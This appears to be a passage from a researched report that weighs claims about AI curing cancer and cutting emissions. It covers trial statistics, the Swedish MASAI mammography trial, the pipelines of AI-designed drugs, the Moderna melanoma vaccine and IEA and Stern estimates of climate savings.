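The best example of AI solving a hard problem in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's 3D shape from its chemical sequence. Shape matters because a drug has to fit its target protein roughly as a key fits a lock. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. According to Transformer, researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of those shapes by hand.

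According to Transformer's article, this was possible because biologists had spent decades filling the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of sequences and measured structures in a standard format. DeepMind also knew exactly what the program should produce, and laboratories already had ways to check the answers.

Cancer researchers have none of these advantages. According to *The patient puzzle*, a blog post by Turbine, a company that works on predicting how patients will respond to drugs, the Cancer Genome Atlas is the gold standard for patient data but has only about 800 cases with a record of the tumour's molecular profile, the treatment and the outcome. The Protein Data Bank held well over 100,000 structures when DeepMind trained AlphaFold. Cancer data is also harder to collect. Measuring everything inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy can't show how the same cells would have changed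 over time. A treatment might be a pill, a vaccine or a living cell, and nobody can tell quickly whether it works.

Kelsey Piper, whose blog published *The costs of caution*, made a similar point in a debate held by the magazine The Argument. She expects AI to transform the world but is sceptical that it will cure cancer. She argued that language models do well at tasks with verifiable results, which many of the tasks involved in curing cancer lack. Her opponent, Jerusalem Demsas, was cautiously optimistic in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026) because so much of diagnosis is pattern matching. Nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread, so finding more tumours early would save many lives even without a cure. The two positions are compatible because radiologists have large collections of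 scans with known results, which makes detection one of the parts of cancer medicine that most resemble protein folding.

Computers can't make up for the missing data by simulating the body from the laws of physics, either. Javorsky estimates that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with the Earth covered in AI chips. But AlphaFold beat decades of physical modelling without such a simulation, by learning shortcuts from examples. Amodei hopes a general AI would speed up the building of many more specialised tools like it, though somebody would still have to supply the examples for each one.

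### How long a trial has to take

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need many patients to tell such a small effect from chance.

A standard formula supports him. With two equal groups and the usual statistical standards, a trial has to run until about 31.4 / (ln *h*)² patients have died, where *h* is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old treatment. A trial of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (*h* = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths, while a trial of one that halves it needs about 65.

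How long it takes to observe 65 deaths depends on the cancer. Demsas's survival figures imply that, if the death rate is steady, a one-year trial with about 430 patients could show that a drug halves deaths from breast cancer that has spread. For localised breast cancer, which has a five-year survival rate of 99%, a trial would need to follow about 8,700 patients for five years. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore plausible for advanced cancers but much less so for early ones. This is a problem for his forecast, because he is most excited about drugs that stop tumours very early, and a 95% fall in new cases can come only from prevention.

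In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rat experiments predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7% of their final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone, and such a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion.

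Her example shows that being confident in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, but it doesn't rule out that a dramatic effect would. New osteoporosis drugs have to improve on existing treatments, and by the same formula, a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need far fewer patients in its trial.

Amodei's example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Javorsky replied that people fall ill 7 to 10 days after catching COVID, whereas most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's have to follow patients for five or six years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA for more than a decade before the pandemic.

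Part of the delay is bureaucratic, and everyone cited here wants to reduce it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei put the typical time in the American or European regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years and warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system". His forecast therefore depends on governments as well as on AI. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, as well as simulated control groups, which would let trials recruit fewer patients.

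Teslo would start with small early trials, because AI needs human data to learn from. In the United States, a company usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before first testing a drug in people. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told her that trials there start about twice as fast.

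*AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, supports a larger role for AI evidence but calls for regulators to test the models against what happens to real patients, not only against other models. The FDA has taken a more modest first step. In April 2026 it launched two trials whose data it can watch in real time, one of a lymphoma drug and one of a lung cancer drug (Axios, *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*, 2026). This may shorten the agency's reviews, but it won't make patients respond to the drugs any faster.

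### Ways round the waiting

The most practical shortcut is a surrogate endpoint, which is an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour or a change in the blood, used in place of survival. Amodei, Javorsky and Teslo all want better ones. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

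Researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts survival, and that takes long trials. The effort to get regulators to accept bone density, the obvious surrogate in osteoporosis, lasted 12 years. Transformer calls the plan "a bit circular", since AI would need data from slow trials to find the measures that make trials fast. But researchers need the slow trials only once for each measure, and every later trial can then use it.

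AI might also help without anyone understanding how a cancer works. A cancer researcher commenting on *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail* pointed out that doctors used thalidomide and related drugs against blood cancers for years before anyone knew why they worked. A program that picks the right treatment based on a tissue slide would be just as useful, though only a trial could show that its choices keep patients alive.

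Bigger gains would require better experiments before the trials. One reader replied to Teslo at Asimov Press that AGI might build accurate simulations or test drugs on organs grown from a patient's own cells, and get results 100 times faster than a trial does. Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research. They can easily repeat a fixed movement but have trouble with tasks like handling a wriggling mouse pup.

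Some critics think Amodei expects too little. Readers discussing his essay on the forum LessWrong asked why AI should stay only slightly above the best humans for five to ten years. One thought that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and another questioned how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks were unavoidable. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter, but that other shortages will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence can do. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives a lower estimate than his, a speed-up of more than threefold if research keeps its present methods, because some steps can't be compressed. At three times the normal pace, 5 to 10 years would bring 15 to 30 years of progress.

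Defenders of the benefits argument can accept that trials are slow and still expect an enormous gain. In the discussion of *The costs of caution*, one reader objected that trials and manufacturing would delay AI-designed cures for years. Another replied that if AGI arrived in 2035 and testing took until 2040, a cure that people would otherwise have found in 2200 would still come 160 years early.

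That reply also shows that slow trials don't necessarily reduce the harm of delaying AGI. If testing takes five years whenever it starts, delaying AGI from 2035 to 2038 delays the cure from 2040 to 2043. The delay does no harm only if something else would have held up the cure anyway. For example, if researchers can't finish collecting the necessary data until 2045, the cure arrives in 2050 whether AGI comes in 2035 or 2038, unless AGI would have sped up the collection. Javorsky's argument about data therefore weakens premise 4 more than her argument about trials does.

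Amodei also assumes that a working drug will usually reach the people who need it. Demsas's notes to the debate give hepatitis C as a counterexample. Antiviral drugs cure about 95% of the people who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could test several of these claims without waiting for AGI. If AI chooses better drugs, more of its candidates should succeed in phase 2, usually the first real test of whether a drug works. So far, AI-chosen candidates fail about as often as others, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). If large effects shorten trials, past drugs with large effects should have completed their trials sooner than other drugs for the same cancer. To find out whether data is the main limit, researchers could assemble 50,000 complete patient records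 instead of 800 and measure how much the predictions improve.

Researchers can test simulations and lab-grown organs by recording their predictions before a trial and comparing them with what happens to the patients. A method that was right 99% of the time across many diseases would undermine much of the sceptics' case, while one that was no more accurate than tests in mice would support it.

Nobody can run such a test on an AI far smarter than people before it exists, so the LessWrong readers' objection will stay unresolved until then. Data won't settle how certain regulators should be before they approve a drug, either. A lower standard gets good drugs to patients sooner but also lets through more drugs that are useless or harmful, and people who agree on the size of both effects can still want different standards.

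## What trials and drug pipelines show so far

The most rigorous test of AI against cancer so far is a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening in more than 100,000 women. There is less evidence on drugs, because few drugs designed with AI have been in human trials long enough to succeed or fail. Nearly all these systems are narrow AI, so their results are direct evidence on the modest claim that AI will help, but only indirect evidence on what AGI would do.

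### Sweden's mammography trial

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared that practice with reading supported by Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned half of 105,934 women to each method.

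*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds the interval cancers, which are those not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

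| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | About 82 | About 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers (29% more) for only seven more false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings.

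The latest paper mainly examined whether the lighter workload had led to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would count as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI therefore met that standard, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

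Transpara can only read breast scans. Its success is good evidence that narrow AI can improve one step of cancer care, but very weak evidence about whether a general system could find cures.

### Why finding more cancers may not mean fewer deaths

Suppose a woman's cancer will kill her at 70 whatever doctors do. If screening finds it when she is 64 instead of 67, she survives for six years after diagnosis instead of three, but she still dies at 70. Other tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one of those is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

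If all 76 extra cancers found in MASAI's AI group had been about to cause symptoms, that group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers than the standard group, but it had about 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and others might never have turned up. Following both groups for longer would help to tell these cases apart. If the standard group eventually catches up in its total number of cancers, AI was finding them early, but a lasting gap would point to overdiagnosis.

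Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Some of that rise could come from harmless tumours, which count as catches too. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 76 extra cancers found would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%.

The kinds of tumour found are more informative. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but many overdiagnosed tumours would also be small and confined to the breast. The other 23 cancers support the panel's view better. They were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not yet spread beyond the duct or gland where they began. About half were of the highest grade, which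 is the most likely to become dangerous, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported reading saves lives. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' diagnoses, points out that none of MASAI's three analyses included deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome. The trial was also far too small to show an effect on deaths. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, it would take about 2,800 deaths to show that AI cuts breast cancer deaths by a tenth, and the two groups together had only about 775 cancers.

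The indirect case is fairly good. Randomised trials have shown that mammography itself reduces deaths from breast cancer. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Women who take part in organised screening die of breast cancer 20–30% less often, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, though women who attend screening may also be healthier in other ways. Better reading of mammograms could plausibly add to that benefit, but by an unknown amount.

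### Other screening studies

Most studies of AI in mammography have not found the extra cancers that MASAI did. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found practically the same detection rate with AI as with two radiologists (a ratio of 1.01). Many of those studies had weaker designs than MASAI, and they used AI in different ways, some only to save work. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, has demonstrated higher detection. Its main recommendation is to repeat the trial in a second health system.

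Medical software can be hard to move between hospitals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old scans from Britain's National Health Service. The AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that had later appeared between screenings. When it was installed at 12 sites, however, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which it flags a scan. Google is also trying to build AGI, but this was a separate, narrow system.

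The other good randomised evidence is from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the live video. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured cancer cases or deaths, and the first trial's gain was mostly in small adenomas, few of which would have become cancer.

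Using AI may weaken doctors' own skills. In another study, doctors who had got used to AI found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something else that changed between them may explain the drop.

### Broader systems in hospitals

In the 2010s, IBM tried to sell hospitals Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments. It was a version of Watson, which had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it partly on invented patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Published studies of the system mostly measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors, which can't show whether patients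 lived longer. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022. Watson was nowhere near AGI, so its failure is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it does show that winning a public contest can be a poor predictor of usefulness in a clinic.

Large language models are much closer to being general, but few trials have tested them. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The cases were not specifically about cancer, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can learn little from the trial about what current models can do. It is more useful as a warning that an accurate model doesn't automatically make its users accurate. The trial is weak support for having the model work alone, as a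 believer in AGI might propose, because somebody had already gathered the relevant facts and written them down for it, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

A second test more directly addresses the problem of slow cancer trials, which struggle to find enough patients. Research staff checked 355 charts of people with lung or colorectal cancer to see who was eligible for a trial. They were right 76.5% of the time with a language model's help and 71.1% without it, but took about 37 minutes a chart either way. *AI is finding drugs faster*, an article for investors by Heffernan, reports the result. The gain is modest, on a task that looks well suited to a language model.

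### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Drug regulators have no category for AI-discovered drugs. The US FDA, for example, doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so anyone counting these drugs has to choose a definition. The strictest definition requires AI to have both picked the target (the molecule in the body that the drug should act on) and designed the drug. Loose definitions include any drug whose developers used machine learning at any stage.

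Most of the drugs fall in between. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a comparison by the health data company IQVIA of drugs with verified AI involvement. In the largest group, AI had designed a molecule, typically for a target biologists already knew. In a smaller group, researchers had used AI to find the target.

A well-designed molecule should be absorbed properly and do little damage elsewhere in the body, which helps in phase 1, where researchers test safety and dose on a few dozen people. But even a perfect molecule will fail in phase 2 if its target does not drive the disease.

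### How many there are and how they fare

An analysis in the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, which Heffernan summarises, found that 129 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials by March 2026. About 74 of them (57.3%) were cancer drugs. Only five of the 129 had reached phase 3, the large trials that compare a drug with existing treatment. Haque and Sai-Palm counted 117 drugs in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and eight phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Looser counts exceed 173.

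Estimates of success differ a lot. The table shows the share of drugs entering human trials that would pass both phase 1 and phase 2, calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each phase.

| Drugs | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, industry association's figures | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| All drugs, FDA's rough figures | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| AI drugs, 2024 analysis | 80–90% | 40% | 32–36% |
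| AI drugs, *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 15% |
| AI drugs at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | Same as similar companies | 22%, if those match the 29% average |

The optimistic 2024 figures come from the Boston Consulting Group. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) reports the phase 1 result and takes this to mean that AI is very good at designing molecules that behave like drugs. The phase 2 result is much less certain. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the investment research firm PitchBook used the same range for phase 1 and 40% for phase 2, but noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. If AI drugs were no better than others, four or more successes out of ten would still happen about a third of the time.

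The business press, including PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, has been reporting a newer trial success rate of 45% for AI drug developers, against the usual 29%. Heffernan traces a 45% estimate to the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which based it on 46 programmes, roughly half of them still running.

In the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* figures, AI drugs do better than other drugs in phase 1, worse in phase 2, and exactly as well overall. One possible reason is that young companies, keen to show investors progress, move weak drugs forward that a large company would have dropped. Roland argues against this explanation because it would mean a lower phase 2 rate, which IQVIA didn't find. The IQVIA group was small, though, and its rate of 75% is barely above the 70% that the FDA gives for drugs in general, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.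 However, more than half of the AI drugs are for cancer, and cancer drugs fail more often than most, so comparing AI drugs with all drugs somewhat understates how well they do.

AI has probably made phase 1 failures rarer but not yet changed the phase 2 failure rate. Sceptics of the case for AGI can argue that success in phase 2 depends on knowledge of human disease, which designing molecules does not supply. Defenders can reply that narrow tools were never going to provide this knowledge, but a general AI scientist might. Comparing drugs whose targets AI chose with drugs for which it designed only the molecule would help to decide between these views, but too few drugs with AI-chosen targets have finished phase 2.

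### Whether any has been approved

By December 2026 the FDA had approved one cancer drug that could reasonably be called AI-discovered. On 23 September it approved lirafugratinib for people with a rare bile duct cancer driven by changes in a gene called FGFR2, for whom earlier treatment had not been enough. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug with a platform that combines laboratory experiments with computer models, some of which use machine learning. Tumours shrank in 46% of the 116 patients in the trial. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much longer the drug lets people live.

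Two months later, AIAIAI.FYI's tracker still listed no approved AI-discovered drug. The disagreement is over what counts as AI-discovered. Lirafugratinib counts if machine learning only has to contribute to the design, but not if AI also has to find the target, since researchers already knew that FGFR2 mattered in this cancer. The next candidate, zasocitinib, is not a cancer drug. The FDA is due to decide on it in early 2027, and people already dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its designers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning.

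China has also approved an AI-assisted drug, for COVID-19. Chemists narrowed a library of 49 billion compounds to about 100 promising ones without the AI model, which then cut those to nine in a few days. Six of the nine worked well in tests, according to Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. Discovery and trials took three and a half years in total, which is very fast, though trials for a short infection are quicker than trials for cancer.

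The near absence of approvals is weaker evidence against AI than critics suggest. The first drug designed with AI entered human trials in January 2020, and its developer dropped it two years later. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, so even a successful drug that entered trials in January 2020 would not be expected on the market until 2028.

### Isomorphic Labs, Insilico and Recursion

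Isomorphic Labs is the company to watch for progress on Demis Hassabis's promise about curing all disease, because he runs it. Alphabet set it up in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines, and cancer is one of its two main fields. Hassabis first said it would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved that to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, on top of about $2.7 billion raised earlier. It also announced "positive preclinical results" and described its first drugs as still on their way to trials.

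The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports the company's claim that, in its own tests, its newest model is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how drugs fit the proteins least like those in the training data. None of the company's drugs has yet treated a patient. If a first drug entered trials at the start of 2027 and took the median time, it would reach the market in 2035, about when Hassabis suggested that AI might have helped to cure everything.

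Insilico Medicine is further along and has the clearest example of AI both proposing a drug's target and designing the molecule. The company went from target to molecule in about 18 months. The drug, rentosertib, treats a scarring disease of the lungs rather than cancer. In a mid-stage trial, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. A phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main result in late 2029.

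The cancer drugs are at a much earlier stage. Insilico's drug for mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, shrank tumours in two of the five patients whose response doctors could assess at the highest dose so far. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Recursion, which tests huge numbers of compounds on cells and uses AI to interpret the images, reports that tumours shrank in two patients with endometrial cancer. Iambic, a smaller company, has a drug for cancers with a protein called HER2, which shrank tumours in 19 of 53 patients on the higher doses.

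The companies reported all of these figures themselves, from trials without a comparison group. There have also been ordinary failures. In May 2025 Recursion ended work on a tumour drug that had shown little effect in phase 2, and three months later Schrödinger stopped a leukaemia drug after doctors linked it to two deaths. So far the record looks much like that of other early cancer drugs.

The software behind these drugs is mostly built for narrow tasks, although Isomorphic now also uses AI agents that reason about biology. The drugs' success or failure would therefore not directly test AGI.

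### Who deserves credit for the Moderna vaccine

On 19 August 2026, Moderna and Merck announced that a vaccine against melanoma, a skin cancer, had succeeded in phase 3 when patients took it with Merck's immunotherapy drug Keytruda. *Promising Results for mRNA Cancer Vaccine from Moderna and Merck* (Park, 2026) described the result as a sign of how personal cancer treatment is becoming. The AI companies had little to do with it, though some of their supporters claimed credit for it.

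Each patient gets a different vaccine. Technicians compare the genes in the patient's tumour and healthy cells, then choose up to 34 of the tumour's mutations. The vaccine carries instructions for making protein fragments with those mutations, so the immune system learns to attack cells that have them. The trial enrolled 1,137 people whose melanoma had been completely removed by surgery, and gave two-thirds the vaccine with Keytruda and the rest Keytruda alone, according to Business Today's *Merck, Moderna cancer vaccine clears Phase 3 milestone in melanoma*.

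Full results followed in October. *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) reported that the vaccine cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%. KSL's *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%* reported that 82.2% of the vaccinated patients were free of cancer after two years, compared with 70% of the others. Doctors would have to vaccinate about eight people for one more to be free of cancer at that point. It is too early to know whether vaccinated patients live longer. One analyst became less optimistic about other cancers because melanoma was supposed to be the best case.

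In August many people in the technology industry said on X that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer called that "a huge stretch" because the first trials began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It dates them to September 2022, but an earlier trial must have been under way by 2021, because researchers had followed its 157 patients for more than five years by mid-2026, according to BioSpace's *ASCO: Moderna's mRNA-based melanoma vaccine shows 'encouraging' 5-year survival*.

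Given the dates, a chatbot can't have invented the vaccine, but other kinds of AI could have helped. Machine learning is much older than ChatGPT, and Transformer accepts that Moderna used it in developing the vaccine. It would be an obvious tool for choosing which mutations to target, because a tumour may have hundreds and only some of them will provoke the immune system. Such software is narrow and handles one step in a treatment that also depends on cheap gene sequencing, decades of work on mRNA and the discovery of drugs like Keytruda.

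The trial also can't show how much AI contributed, because it compared people who got the vaccine with people who didn't, which measures the effect of the whole package. To measure the software's contribution, Moderna would have to give one group vaccines based on mutations the program chose and another group vaccines based on mutations chosen by a simpler rule, then compare how often cancer came back in each group.

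## Climate change: estimated savings and measured emissions

Claims about what AI will do for the climate rest on models, mostly of the year 2035. Researchers could test AI on mammograms by using it for half of the women in a trial, but they cannot run such a trial on the atmosphere. AI's own electricity use is easier to track because data centres are already consuming that electricity.

### How AI could help

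Most of the proposed uses would save energy that people now waste. Grid operators must constantly match supply to demand, which is harder when much of the supply depends on wind and sunshine. With better forecasts, they can keep fewer fossil-fuel plants on standby and switch off fewer wind turbines. According to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), a forecasting model in Chile that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier ones has let the grid absorb more wind power. In eight European countries, software adjusts the heating and cooling of 250,000 buildings to suit grid conditions. This can cut demand by about two gigawatts when the grid is under strain, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

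The savings from any single use tend to be modest. According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, AI can save around 10% of a building's energy by better controlling heating and air conditioning, and 5–10% of a vehicle's by improving routes and driving. AI can also find methane leaks in satellite images, so that oil and gas companies can repair them sooner. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that existing power lines could carry up to 175 gigawatts more with AI managing them.

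AI can also search for new materials. At an American laboratory, it predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard physics calculation, and one candidate might reduce the lithium a battery needs by about 70%. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's program GNoME proposed more than two million crystal structures. Chemists can search in the same way for solids that capture carbon dioxide. As with drugs, these programs produce candidates, and somebody still has to make each one, test it and find a way to manufacture it cheaply.

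Fusion reactors, which release energy by joining atomic nuclei, use magnets to hold an extremely hot gas called a plasma in place. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed that a program trained in simulation could adjust the magnets quickly enough to control it. Engineers still have other problems to solve, such as building reactor walls that can withstand the radiation, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet.

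All these uses are forms of mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Most weather forecasting is a form of adaptation, which means limiting the harm from warming that happens anyway. Examples include Google's FloodHub, which predicts floods up to five days ahead and covers more than 80 countries, and the hurricane model that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in August 2026. A good forecast can save many lives without reducing emissions, so these systems are evidence that AI can help people live with climate change, but not that it can stop it.

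### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

AGI would help the climate most if people did not know how to stop emitting, and to some extent they don't. Stern and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 would come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. The agency later lowered that share to about 35%, which is still large and includes cleaner ways of making steel and cement.

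Other technologies are already spreading. Between 2010 and 2024, solar power grew from about 30 to 2,000 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and electric cars rose from 0.01% to more than 20% of car sales. Both were invented long before 2010, and their prices fell as factories learned to mass-produce them, with substantial government help.

The main obstacle to more clean electricity is often construction. In January 2026, wind and solar projects totalling 225 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, and wind and solar farms rarely run at full power, but Texas clearly does not lack ideas for clean power. Spencer and Singh report that connecting to the grid can take five to ten years in many places, and getting a new transformer can take two to three.

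Money and regulation matter too. Africa has about 60% of the world's best places for solar power but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. Stern and colleagues think AI could help by pooling data on how past projects fared, since investors often overestimate the risk in countries they know little about. This would lower borrowing costs only where investors overestimate the risk. In many countries, regulators let electricity companies earn a fixed return on what they build, a rule they could change without AI. Under this rule, a company may prefer a new power line to software that gets more out of an old one.

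The IEA found that technologies such as solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and air conditioning took more than 30 years on average to get from invention to the first commercial product, and another 20 to reach the mass market. Even if AI eliminated the first stage, a technology invented in 2030 would not be in wide use until about 2050.

A believer in AGI can reply that it would also shorten the 20 years by designing factories, preparing permit applications and running robots. There is some evidence for this, since about half of the gap in battery production costs between China and the European Union comes from China's more efficient manufacturing, which depends on advanced automation. But faster factories don't resolve objections from people who don't want a power line near their homes. Intelligence therefore looks more valuable for cement and steel, which still lack good substitutes, than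 for electricity, where the main task is to build technology that already exists.

### The IEA's estimate

The IEA published its main estimate in its April 2025 report, *Energy and AI*. The report considered only uses of AI that people had already tried. It scaled up the savings from individual case studies to whole sectors, assuming that many barriers to adoption would disappear but that some would remain, such as a lack of digital equipment in some regions.

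In this "Widespread Adoption Case", AI would save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which is around 5% of energy-related emissions that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). Companies rarely publicise projects that saved nothing, so scaling up from published cases may well overstate the typical saving.

The agency doesn't predict this. It says there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure such wide adoption, so the real effect could be marginal. Rebound effects, in which a more efficient or convenient technology leads people to use more energy, could also cancel the savings. For example, driverless cars might draw passengers from trains and buses.

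The estimate leaves out breakthroughs, so it is a poor test of the boldest claims for AGI. If an AI invented a cheap way to make cement without emissions, the emissions avoided would be in addition to the 1.4 billion tonnes.

In their 2026 update, Spencer and Singh estimate that AI could save 13.5 exajoules of energy in 2035. That is slightly more than Indonesia uses in a year, and 3% of the roughly 450 exajoules the whole world uses. They conclude that AI cannot replace ordinary policies on efficiency and clean technology. They also report that the obstacle energy companies cite most often is a lack of digital skills among their own staff. Another obstacle is that only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which supply much of the data the AI software needs.

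Economic growth could use up much of the saving. The update's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The saving and this increase may be measured at slightly different points in the energy system, but they are similar enough in size that AI could make the world more efficient without reducing its energy use.

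### Stern's estimate

Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, and his colleagues estimate a much larger saving from only three sectors: 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. That would equal 5–9% of the world's current greenhouse gas emissions.

| Sector | What AI would do | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Get more usable power from wind and solar farms | 1.8 |
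| Meat and dairy | Make alternative proteins tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourage sharing and improve batteries and charging | 0.5–0.6 |

The researchers assume that a new product's market share follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. A product's position on the curve depends on how affordable, attractive and easy to get it is. The researchers rated each of these on a five-step scale for 2035, once with AI and once without, and converted the ratings into market shares. They based the shapes of the curves on the history of similar products, but the ratings for 2035 are judgements.

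Food accounts for 2.1 of the 2.2 billion tonnes between the low and high estimates, and more than half of the high estimate depends on what people choose to eat. Without AI, alternative proteins such as plant-based meat would have 8–14% of the market in 2035. In the most ambitious scenario, AI helps make them as cheap as meat and dairy in every category, and their share rises to 27–50%.

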